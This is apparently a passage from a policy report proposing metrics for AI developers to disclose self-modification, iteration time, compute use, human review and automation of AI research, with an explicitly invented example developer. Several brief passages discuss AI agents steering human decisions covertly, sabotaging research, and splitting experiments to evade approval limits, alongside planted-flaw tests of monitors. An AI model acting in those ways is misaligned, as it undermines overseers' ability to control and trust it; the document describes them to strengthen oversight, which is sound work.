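A report on self-modification would need seven fields. Hope's developers have published enough to illustrate most of them.

| Field | What the developer would state | Example: Hope |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The part that changed, and the model version in use | Tools, prompts, memory and core code |
| Kind of change | Weights, scaffold, memory or a contribution to a successor, with counts of edits proposed, accepted and released | Mostly scaffold and memory; 1,522 reviewed attempts and 1,085 commits |
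| Trigger | The event that prompted the change | Complaints from users, faults the agent found, or its own plans for improvement |
| Human approval | Who could approve or block the change, and at what stage | AI models review edits; the owner sets the review mode and can halt the agent |
| Tests before and after | Results on the same tests, and whether the agent could see or alter them | Automatic checks on each edit; benchmark scores come from separate, frozen versions |
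| Ability to reverse | What a rollback restores, and whether anyone has tried it | Return to an earlier reviewed version |
| Ancestry | Earlier models and versions that contributed, and what each supplied | Full code history; changes of model subject to audit |

The entry on tests should report how the system compares with both the previous version and a fixed earlier one. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that rejected any edit that made it fail a task it had previously solved. Five similar edits passed this check while small, undetected side effects built up. The sixth then caused a 14% drop in performance, although no single edit had broken the rule.

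The tests also have to cover errors that people don't normally see. In Akhtyamov's simulation, a program for screening bank customers had to adapt to a new interpretation of the rules. Staff reviewed every customer it flagged but only 5% of those it cleared, so they saw most false alarms and few missed cases. When the program accepted any edit that reduced the visible errors, 309 of the 550 accepted edits were harmful. In one scenario, it eventually missed about 80% of the customers it should have flagged, while its false-alarm rate looked ideal. When each edit had to pass a test on fully labeled past cases, the program accepted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none was harmful on a separate set of past cases. The proposals came from a random search, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test would catch harmful edits written by a language model.

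A name and a time are a useful minimum for recording approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends logging the date and author (human or agent) of every change to an agent's stored skills, and having a person review new skills before the agent keeps them.

*Layered Mutability* (2026) points out that restoring an agent's old instruction file may not undo the memories the agent formed while following the new one, or any training that used those memories. A developer that claims it can reverse a change should therefore say whether the rollback covers memory and later training as well as code.

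The ancestry field helps developers find affected models that a rollback would not fix. Suppose model A writes practice tasks for model B, and B then grades the answers used to train model C. If the developer later discovers that A's tasks rewarded insecure code, withdrawing A would not fix B or C, but the record shows that B trained directly on those tasks and that C may have learned to write insecure code from B's grades.

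## What is iteration time, and how can it be measured?

Iteration time is the elapsed time of a development cycle. One kind is the time between a model and the earlier model that helped to build it, which readers could work out if a developer added dates to its ancestry records. AI companies run shorter development cycles within longer ones, so a standard would need at least five measurements, each with a start and an end that staff can find in the company's records.

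| Clock | Starts when | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
| One experiment | A person or agent submits the job | The planned test results are available |
| Idea to result | Someone first records the idea | The team records a decision to adopt, drop or extend it |
| Full training run | The full-size model takes its first training step | The run produces its final weights |
| Internal generations | Staff can first use a model for ordinary research | Staff can first use its successor |
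| Public releases | Customers can first use a model | Customers can first use its successor |

Small choices in these definitions can change the figures a lot. If an experiment waits 20 hours for free processors and then runs for 4, the first clock shows 24 hours, but a company that started timing when the job began running would report 4 hours.

Training runs also stop and restart. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, 419 of them unplanned. More than 90% of the time was still spent on useful training. A report should therefore give both the calendar time and the time spent training.

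"Generation" is harder to define, because a company may give its researchers slightly updated weights every week. One workable rule is to count a new generation when a model replaces the one researchers use by default, and to state whether it came from a new full training run or further training of the old model.

Short iteration times matter for oversight because many experiments can finish before a human reviews the first. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at the safety organization Apollo Research, quotes Anthropic as saying that human reviews of its agents' transcripts almost always happen within a week. In a week, a team could run 84 two-hour experiments in sequence. The paper proposes measuring review time separately, as the total time from an agent's action to an automatic flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a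 fix. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

### When the best model stays inside the company

Public release dates are the easiest of the five clocks for outsiders to follow, and the least informative. Suppose a company's researchers get new models in January, June, September and November, but customers get only the January and November ones. The internal intervals are five, three and two months, but the public sees one interval of ten months. The company would look slow even though its cycle was getting shorter. A company can also look faster than it is if it trains one generation and releases three sizes of it a month apart.

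The delay between training and release can be long. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Toner and colleagues warn that the gap between the best internal and public models may widen if research accelerates. The gap could widen even if the delay stayed the same, because developers would make more progress in, say, six months.

Pistillo and colleagues point out that companies' published model reports cover individual models at public release, so they don't fill this gap. METR's assessment of Anthropic went further by covering performance data for unreleased models, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators didn't have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

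### Ten experiments at once

A team that runs ten five-day experiments in parallel gets ten results in five days, while a team that runs them one at a time gets one. The first team has ten times the output, but both have the same experiment time. If each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, both teams will need 50 days for ten rounds.

Parallel work does help when the experiments are independent. The first team can find out which of ten learning rates works best in five days, while the second needs 50. The first team is then ten times faster by the idea-to-result clock, but no faster by the experiment clock. Parallel work can also make each experiment slower. If the first team starts 20 experiments at once on the same computers and each takes ten days, it still gets two results a day but waits twice as long for each one.

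Pistillo and colleagues write that AI development can run only as fast as its slowest stage. This is true of the rate at which a team finishes experiments, but the time each experiment takes depends on every stage. Suppose an experiment needs one day of coding, five of training and two of review, and the training computers can handle only one experiment at a time. Each experiment takes eight days, and a team that keeps the computers busy finishes one every five days. If agents reduced the coding time to almost nothing, each experiment would take about seven days, but the team would still finish one every five.

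### Amdahl's law

The standard way to calculate how much a faster step shortens a whole cycle comes from computer design. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, argued that adding processors to a computer would bring limited gains, because some of the work has to happen in sequence. In the usual form of Amdahl's law, p is the share of the original time that an improvement affects and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The whole process then speeds up by

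S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a 100-hour development cycle includes 40 hours of coding and agents make the coding ten times faster, the coding takes 4 hours and everything else still takes 60. The cycle then takes 64 hours, a speed-up of 100/64, or about 1.56. Even if the coding took no time, the cycle would take 60 hours and the speed-up would be only about 1.67.

The law also implies that later automation produces larger speed-ups than earlier automation. If agents then made another 40 hours of the cycle ten times faster, the cycle would fall from 64 hours to 28, a further 2.3-fold speed-up. Doing the same for the last 20 hours would cut it to 10, a further 2.8-fold speed-up. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this gives companies a growing incentive to remove the remaining human steps, including review.

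A figure published by Anthropic shows how much time the human steps can take. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that human attention is now the bottleneck for the output of the company's agents. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the same study that agents spend about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The article's summary line describes this as 80% of the delays, a different quantity that would not indicate how long the sessions take.

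In a ten-hour session of this kind, the agent works for two hours and waits eight hours for people to reply. An agent ten times as fast would finish in 8.2 hours, a speed-up of 1.22. If people instead replied twice as quickly, the session would take six hours, a speed-up of 1.67.

The 80% describes individual sessions and shouldn't be applied to a whole development cycle. A session is one conversation between a person and an agent, and the person may have several open. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." An agent may wait for an hour while its user does something more urgent in another session, without delaying the project. Waiting time could also distort other figures. Wilmers and colleagues found that interactive agent hours outnumbered employees' hours six to one by August. If the agent hours include waiting, the agents were active for about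 1.2 hours for every hour an employee worked.

Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same, but people choose to do different work when code becomes easier to write. In the comments on an article about Anthropic's coding gains, written by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, one reader worked out that if researchers spend half their time on other tasks that they can't speed up, and write only the code they need, their code output can't more than double. Another said that easier coding lets people test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that code commits by Anthropic's software engineers rose fivefold in six months. Under the first reader's assumptions, faster coding alone can't explain an increase that large. The engineers may also be writing code that they wouldn't have bothered with before, committing it in smaller pieces, or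 spending less time on everything else.

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, makes a similar objection to measures of "current work acceleration". The commenter suggests distinguishing serial labor acceleration, which is like having the same staff think faster, from parallel labor acceleration, which is like having more staff. The distinction matters for iteration time because extra staff can't shorten a chain of experiments in which each depends on the one before.

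### Shorter cycles and faster progress

A shorter cycle doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Suppose a company used to produce a new model every six months, each four times better than the last on some measure, and now produces one every three months, each twice as good. Its cycle has halved, but its models still improve 16-fold in a year. To tell whether progress has changed, a reader needs to know how much the models improve in each cycle as well as how long the cycle takes.

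One measure of achievement is effective compute, the amount of computation an older method would have needed for the same result. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a benchmark score takes half as much computation to reach this year as last year, a twofold gain in efficiency. If a company also trains its new model with three times as much computation, its effective compute has grown sixfold.

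The calculation assumes that new methods are more efficient than old ones by a single fixed factor, and there may not be one. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times as much computation. A company could therefore report quite different growth in effective compute depending on the scale at which it compared methods. The measure also doesn't capture the upper limit of performance. The computation needed to score 50% might fall every year while the best score anyone can reach stays at 75%.

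A capability index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number for each model. The research group Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, with an uncertainty range of about seven points. Researchers can use an index to compare models between companies and over long periods, because it doesn't depend on any one test that models eventually master. But a point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of research or useful work, and outsiders can score only the models they can test.

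METR's task time horizon uses a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a human. METR times hired programmers on a set of tasks, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human completion time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI gives an example of a task, rewriting a trading program to run on graphics processors, which takes human programmers about eight hours. GPT-2, from 2019, could manage tasks that take people about two seconds, and GPT-5, from 2025, could manage tasks that take them about three hours.

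A model with a three-hour horizon might finish a task in ten minutes or take all day, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model works or how much time it saves. The horizon also depends on the required reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the 80% horizon, which METR reads from the same curve, is always much shorter. The tasks are mostly software engineering, where success is easy to check, so the measure leaves out much of what researchers do, such as choosing a direction or coordinating with other teams.

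Measured time horizons also depend on the set of tasks. In January 2026, METR removed flawed tasks and increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had previously estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold per year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth on the revised benchmark at about tenfold per year, or doubling about every three and a half months. A standard that used time horizons would have to require recalculating older models' results whenever the tasks changed.

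These measures can also give different results for the same period. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024 and compares it with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Even a single assessment can give a wide range. According to Lorica, METR's estimate for Anthropic runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the evaluators analyze the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when they include other companies' models.

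### Thresholds with different baselines

Three developers have written the speed of AI progress into their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions that particular capabilities trigger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy refers to two years of progress, at the average 2018–2024 pace, happening in a single year. The October 2024 version measured this progress in effective compute. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold per year on average, so two years of growth would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

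The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. One way to reach "Critical" is to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. The other is to be a superhuman research scientist, regardless of how quickly new generations are produced.

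Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 described AI progress "substantially accelerating" from 2020–2024 rates and gave a doubling as an example. The September 2025 version refers only to "historical rates", without a number or a period.

| Threshold | What it measures | How much | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress in a year | Twice as much | Average of 2018–2024 |
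| OpenAI, High | Help for each researcher | A mid-career engineer's worth | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Time for one generation | One fifth | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Rate of progress | For example, twice as fast | 2020–2024 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Rate of progress | Substantially faster | Unspecified |

Converting one of these thresholds into another requires knowing how fast progress was in each baseline period, in a common unit. Suppose progress averaged one unit per year in 2018–2024 but reached 1.5 units in 2024. Anthropic's threshold would then be two units per year, and OpenAI's Critical threshold would be 7.5. If 2024 was an average year, OpenAI's Critical threshold would be five units per year. Both OpenAI figures assume that a "generation" is a fixed amount of progress, which the framework doesn't establish. OpenAI's High level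 can't be placed on this scale because it describes help for researchers, not a rate of progress.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled uses another baseline, the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, as Pistillo and colleagues note. If progress in that period was already faster than the 2018–2024 average used in Anthropic's policy, the current rate would be more than twice that average. Anthropic's definition also concerns progress "attributable to AI", and Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

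Small differences in wording therefore matter a lot near a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the confidential version, it gave a central estimate slightly under two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. With a measure this uncertain, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless, and "about two" would have been more accurate.

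### Two elapsed-time measures that already work

Other parts of computing have standard ways to measure elapsed time. MLPerf Training, a benchmark for AI hardware and software, measures how long a system takes to train a specified model on specified data until it reaches a target score. For one image-recognition model, the target was 75.9% accuracy. The timing rules, set out in *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson and colleagues, 2020), start the clock when the system first accesses the training data and exclude system start-up and up to 20 minutes of model preparation. Because training times vary by chance, participants run image tasks five times and other tasks ten times, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest. They also disclose their hardware and code, and other participants review the submissions.

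The times are comparable because the target is fixed. Frontier training runs have no fixed target, since each company is trying to reach a level nobody has reached. Under a standard, every developer could repeat the same small reference project each quarter, such as improving a small model to a set score, and report the time and computing it took. The project would have to change regularly, because agents could reuse the previous quarter's solution.

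DORA, a research program on software delivery that is now part of Google, measures work that has no fixed target. Its best-known measures are how often a team deploys software, how long a change takes to go from committed code to live use (lead time), how often changes cause failures, and how quickly the team recovers. Any team can find these events in its own records. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim explain that they left design work out of lead time because it is often unclear when to start timing it. Measuring the time from idea to result has the same problem, so a developer should also report the time from the first code commit to the result, which is easier to verify.

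DORA measures failure as well as speed. If a team halves its lead time by skipping tests, its recorded failures will probably rise. For AI research, Chan and colleagues propose reporting the share of AI-generated work that has defects and how long the defects take to find, which would provide the same check.

DORA gets much of its data from surveys that ask about events, such as how long a change takes to reach users. Asking researchers how much faster AI makes them is much less reliable. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly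 because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

### What to report for each clock

| Clock | Time | Computing used | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment | Median, 10th and 90th percentiles; waiting and running time separately | Median and total GPU-hours | Number started, finished and failed; average number running at once |
| Idea to result | Median, 10th and 90th percentiles, counting unfinished projects; time from first commit | GPU-hours per project, including the agents' own use | Share adopted and dropped; waits for people; defects found later |
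| Full training run | Calendar and active time for every run, with median and range | Total computation; number and type of chips | Interruptions; which stages of training the figure includes |
| Internal generations | Every interval, with median and range | All research and training computing between the two models | Change in scores on a fixed set of tests |
| Public releases | Every interval, with median and range; delay since first internal use | Computing used to train the released model | Score gap between the best internal and public models |

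The median is better than the average here because a few very long projects can dominate an average. But the median can mislead when the mix of work changes. Suppose a team runs 100 five-day experiments in one quarter. In the next quarter it runs the same 100, and its agents add 300 one-hour tests. The median falls from five days to one hour, although no experiment has become shorter. Developers should therefore group experiments by the amount of computing they use and give a median for each group.

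A standard also needs a rule for counting unfinished projects. If a team starts nine projects, and five finish after 10, 12, 15, 20 and 40 days while four are still running after 60, the median is 15 days for the finished projects but 40 for all nine. A company that left out the unfinished projects would therefore report a cycle less than half as long, and it would look fastest when it had just started many new projects.

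Companies should report the number of processors used alongside every time measurement, because adding processors can shorten the time. A training run that needs 24 million GPU-hours takes 100 days on 10,000 GPUs and, if the work divides perfectly, 50 days on 20,000. Without the number of GPUs, an outsider could attribute the shorter time to an AI system that had learned to do research faster, when it came from a larger data center.

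## What other information would make developers comparable?

Suppose two developers each report that their median time from idea to result fell from 20 days to 10. One hired 300 researchers and doubled its computing power. The other kept the same staff and computers, handed more of the work to agents and stopped checking most code changes by hand. The first would probably have to spend a lot more to halve the time again, while the second might manage it by switching to a better model. The second is also more likely to have let errors through. Their reports would show neither difference. Readers would also struggle to interpret a search that tested 200 designs without knowing whether it used most of a company's research computing or a thousandth of it.

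Reports on search, self-modification and iteration time therefore need context about staff, computing and human review. In their March paper, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics in four groups: experimental metrics from tests on AI systems, survey metrics from questions to researchers, operational metrics from records of daily work, and organizational metrics from a company's staffing, budget and policies. They rate each metric for feasibility (how easily a company could collect it) and sensitivity (how much a company might lose by sharing it).

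| Group | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI's performance on AI research tasks | High | Low |
| Experimental | People, AI and mixed teams compared on such tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | How often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Tests for misaligned behavior, such as sabotage | High | Low to moderate |
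| Experimental | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed result | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Survey | AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Operational | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
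| Operational | Incidents in which AI tried to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organizational | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Organizational | Distribution of computing | Moderate to high | High |
| Organizational | Capital share: computing as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Organizational | Permission list: what AI may do, and with whose approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

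The organizational metrics are fairly easy to produce because companies already count staff, track spending and plan how to use their chips. These metrics can also reveal a company's strategy, so none is rated low in sensitivity.

The number of researchers is obvious context, but it's a poor sign of automation by itself. Agents could let a company manage with fewer people, or they could lead it to hire more by making each person more valuable while some step still needs a human. Chan and colleagues would count staff by team, leaving out business, marketing and legal staff and people who build products on top of existing models. People could still disagree about whether to count the engineers who maintain research computers.

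### Who does the work and who approves it

Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how researchers spend their time by using AI software to classify what is on their screens. It would separate ordinary research activities, such as writing code, designing experiments and attending meetings, from time spent directing AI, reviewing its output or fixing its mistakes. The company would report the mean and median share of time for each activity. A shift from ordinary research toward working with AI would be strong evidence of automation, although a change in the company's priorities could also affect the figures. The software would miss work done away from the screen, such as solving a problem on a walk, and employees may reasonably object to having their screens watched.

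Along with time figures, developers need to report how much work people reviewed. If a researcher spends 12 hours a week reviewing 60 AI-written changes, each change gets 12 minutes. If agents start producing 600 changes a week and the researcher still spends 12 hours reviewing them, each gets 72 seconds. The share of time spent on review is the same in both cases, so it wouldn't show the drop in time per change.

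Chan and colleagues propose a short survey for high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run, dividing computing power among teams or deploying a model. Staff would say whether AI generated the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, raised a concern that changed the outcome or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. They would also rate how crucial AI was and describe any oversight of it. A company could attach the survey to forms that managers already sign. Deciding which decisions count would be hard, and staff may play down AI's role to protect their reputations.

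A person can sign off on a decision without making up their own mind. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were covertly assigned an option to favor, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. They suggest that companies add deliberately flawed proposals to the approval process and report how many of these proposals the human reviewers reject. They also suggest that companies list the decisions they reserve for humans and describe any case in which an agent made one anyway.

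A permission list covers more routine actions, such as changing production code, starting training runs or opening sensitive data. For each action, the company would state how much human approval it requires by default and any notable exceptions. Chan and colleagues warn that practice may differ from the written rules, since managers can easily grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them.

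Limits on single actions can also do little to restrict the total computing that agents use. If agents need approval only for experiments above 10,000 GPU-hours, they could run 20 experiments of 9,000 GPU-hours each and use 180,000 GPU-hours without approval. Pistillo and colleagues propose reporting the total computing that agents can allocate at their own discretion, treating agents that can coordinate as one group. This total would show how much computing agents could use without exceeding the limit on any single experiment.

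### Where the computing goes

Chan and colleagues would divide a company's computing among training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference (running models for the company's own staff and agents) and external deployment to customers. Comparing internal and external use helps to distinguish automation from ordinary growth. Suppose internal inference doubles from 1 million to 2 million GPU-hours per quarter. If customers' use also doubles, from 4 million to 8 million, the company may simply have grown. If customers' use stays at 4 million, the company has probably shifted toward using AI for its own work. But the ratio of internal to external use would change in the same way if internal use stayed at 1 million and customers' use fell to 2 million, so a company should report amounts as well as shares, although the amounts are especially useful to competitors.

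Companies would need a way to sort their computing into these categories. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a database in which each company logs all of its computing in GPU-hours, with tags for the type of work, user, chip and model. The log would feed a public summary. In one example, research on AI capabilities takes 66% of a company's computing; in another, where the company is "pacing", or deliberately limiting the speed of development, it takes 20%. The method weights the hours by type of chip because an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one.

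The result depends heavily on what counts as capabilities research. A project that makes agents more reliable, for example, could be safety research, product development or both. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that experts would apply fairly consistently and that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. That makes sense for a legal limit, which a loophole could defeat, but in a descriptive report it would overstate capabilities research. Listing doubtful cases separately would be more informative there.

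The unit of measurement can matter as much as the categories. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, would have companies report the share of internal inference that goes to models doing "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. Companies could measure it in arithmetic operations, GPU-hours or tokens, averaged over the month before publication. Suppose a large model writes training code and a small one answers routine questions from staff. Each handles a billion tokens, but the large model needs 100 GPU-hours and the small one 10. The large model's share is 50% in tokens and 91% in GPU-hours, so a standard would have to specify which unit to use.

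### Capital share

The capital share is a simpler measure of how much a company relies on machines:

capital share = computing costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

Capital share is the percentage of a company's total research spending, including pay, computing and other costs, that goes to computing. A company that spends $6 billion out of $8 billion on computing has a capital share of 75%. The share should rise as AI takes over work that people used to do. Chan and colleagues rate the measure highly feasible because companies already track this spending for budgets and taxes, and standard tax definitions of research could help make the figures comparable.

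But prices can change the capital share without any change in automation. If computing prices rise by half and the company buys the same amount, it spends $9 billion out of $11 billion, or 82%. If prices fall by half, it spends $3 billion out of $5 billion, or 60%. Also reporting the share at fixed prices would help, because that figure would stay at 75% in both cases, but a larger training run or wasteful use of chips would still raise it.

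Two companies with the same capital share can also automate research to very different degrees. Suppose both spend $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else, so the capital share is 75% for each. One spends $5 billion of its computing budget on training and experiments and $1 billion on running agents that do research work. The other spends $2 billion on training and experiments and $4 billion on agents, four times as much as the first.

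In their article on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues ask for figures on research spending, broken down into people, computing for experiments and computing for AI workers. They want this breakdown to improve estimates of r, the returns to research effort. If research were fully automated and r were above 1, the growing AI workforce would more than make up for the increasing difficulty of new discoveries, and progress would accelerate. If r were below 1, progress would slow. Central estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, but they rely on limited historical data.

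### Where the proposals agree

The March metrics are one of several lists. The indicators from the CSET workshop came out in January 2026 and the paper by Charnock and colleagues in April. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, set out five categories of information in August, and Pistillo and colleagues published measures of how far companies have handed research over to AI in November. All five lists cover how much responsibility AI has, how often people review its work and, in some form, where the money or computing goes. The workshop report, Charnock and colleagues and IFP also call for companies to describe the gap between their best internal and public models.

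The *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on November 30, 2026, discusses what evidence would help governments and the public follow the automation of AI research. It uses "recursive self-improvement" only for full automation, which needs no human intervention. A standard that adopted this narrower meaning would settle companies' disagreement over the term.

The lists differ more on what is easy or important to collect. Toner and colleagues mark six of their 14 indicators as especially feasible and six as especially valuable. Only three have both marks: AI's ability to complete tasks that take people a long time, the pace of progress in AI research, and researchers' impressions. The size and sophistication of the tasks that companies delegate to AI are marked as especially valuable but not as especially feasible. The distribution of research spending has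 neither mark, whereas Chan and colleagues rate the capital share of that spending as highly feasible to collect. This may be because Toner and colleagues ask for more detail, separating spending on staff, AI tools, agents, synthetic data, data collection and computing.

IFP's list, which builds on the workshop's, covers general AI capabilities and the science behind them, capabilities specific to AI research, companies' automation activities, their risk management and incidents, and the documents that describe how their models should behave. Its most useful addition for comparing companies is a breakdown of progress, in effective compute, into causes such as more training, better algorithms and better data. This could distinguish a company that improves by buying chips from one that improves at the same speed by finding better methods.

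Such a breakdown needs a rule for improvements that work better together. Suppose better data and a better algorithm would each make training 1.5 times as efficient alone, but three times as efficient together. Whichever the company counts second gets credit for a doubling. The standard would have to specify the order or require the calculation in both orders.

Charnock and colleagues concentrate on the models in use. They want to know which tasks internal models do, whether they typically run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and how they score on a few public benchmarks. To limit the burden on companies, they pick four priorities: the worrying behaviors a company monitors and how it would respond to them, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models, its safety measures, and the proportion of changes to its training pipeline that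 a human expert reviews. Only the last is a number that readers could compare directly across companies. The priorities would probably help a regulator judge safety more than compare speed.

Pistillo and colleagues argue that ratios of AI work to human work are becoming less useful because AI now does so much work. OpenAI, for example, ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. At that scale, a further doubling of the agents' output would indicate little about how much control people have kept.

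They prefer automation levels, a six-step scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), for each type of task. They would also flag any line of research in which AI leads every task, because an average can hide it. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and reports that AI leads 26% of the tasks. AI could be leading two or three tasks in each line, or it could be leading all 20 tasks in two lines and the other six elsewhere. In the second case, people would only supervise and approve the results in those two lines.

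The same paper goes further than the others on human review. Chan and colleagues would test whether a company's oversight systems catch an AI told to sabotage research. Pistillo and colleagues would plant flaws, such as code with a backdoor, throughout agents' real work and report how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security already tests screeners this way, by projecting fake weapons onto their X-ray images. The results would make review rates easier to compare, since a company that reviews 10% of changes carefully may catch more than one that skims half of them.

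None of these five lists has a separate entry for architecture search or the length of a development cycle. Self-modification comes up mainly in the paper by Charnock and colleagues, which gives models changing their own weights as an example of a use a company might prohibit.

### A combined template

Most entries on the lists also lack a baseline, though Chan and colleagues would compare computing efficiency with the year before. Charnock and colleagues suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company significantly changes how it uses its internal models. They acknowledge that someone still has to define what counts as a significant change.

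The table below combines the proposals with the measurements for search, self-modification and iteration time. It is a synthesis, not an adopted standard, and the developer, Larkfield, and its figures are invented. Developers would report every row quarterly, with an extra report after a significant change where noted.

| Category | Unit | Boundary | Baseline | Frequency | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
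| Staff time | Headcount; median share of hours | All research and engineering staff, by team | 2025 average | Quarterly | 500 people; 25% of time on reviewing AI work (2025: 10%) |
| Computing | GPU-hours, weighted by chip | All owned and rented chips | 2025 average | Quarterly | 200 million: 45% training and experiments, 15% internal agents (2025: 5%), 40% customers |
| Capital share | % at current and fixed prices | All research spending | 2025 share and prices | Quarterly | 72%, or 68% at 2025 prices (2025: 67%) |
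| Automation | % of tasks at each level | All lines of research | 2025 average | Quarterly | AI leads 20% of tasks (2025: 2%) and every task in 3 of 40 lines |
| Decisions and permissions | Count of decisions; computing agents control | Large training runs, deployments, computing budgets | Previous report | Quarterly and after a change | 12 decisions, 5 adopting AI's advice unchanged; agents control 100,000 GPU-hours a week |
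| Human review | % of changes reviewed; planted flaws missed | All changes to training code | 2025 average | Quarterly | 30% reviewed (2025: 80%); 8 of 50 flaws missed |
| Progress | Score on fixed tests | Best internal and public models | A 2025 reference model | Quarterly and after a major new model | Internal 74, public 66, reference 50 |
| Architecture search | Designs tested; GPU-hours | Every search, including abandoned ones | Best human design with equal computing | Quarterly | 2 searches, 900 designs, 60,000 GPU-hours; 1 design adopted |
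| Self-modification | Edits proposed, accepted and released | Weights, scaffold, memory and successors | Previous version and a fixed 2025 version | Quarterly and after a change in permissions | 1,400 proposed, 90 accepted, 6 released |
| Iteration time | Median days; 10th and 90th percentiles | Idea to result, counting unfinished projects | 2025 average | Quarterly | 12 days; 5 and 40 (2025 median: 20) |

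Larkfield's time from idea to result fell by 40%. Better agents may explain this, but so may lighter review, because people now check 30% of changes instead of 80%, and 8 of the 50 planted flaws got through. The table can't show how much of the gain came from each cause, but a regulator who reads it would know to ask about both. It also shows that architecture searches used only 0.05% of Larkfield's research compute (60,000 of 120 million GPU-hours).

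Most of the rise in Larkfield's capital share, from 67% to 72%, came from higher GPU prices rather than a shift from people to machines. Larkfield paid $3 per GPU-hour for its research computing, or $360 million out of a total of $500 million. At the 2025 price of $2.50, the same computing would have cost $300 million out of $440 million, or 68%.

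## What do developers already disclose by choice, and can the figures be compared?

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish figures for several rows of Larkfield's report, and both borrow from the same proposal. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Denain, Kwon and Ho, lists the tasks that make up AI research and provides a scale for how far AI has automated each one. OpenAI sorts its figures by the listed tasks, and Anthropic uses the scale to report how far its own work is automated.

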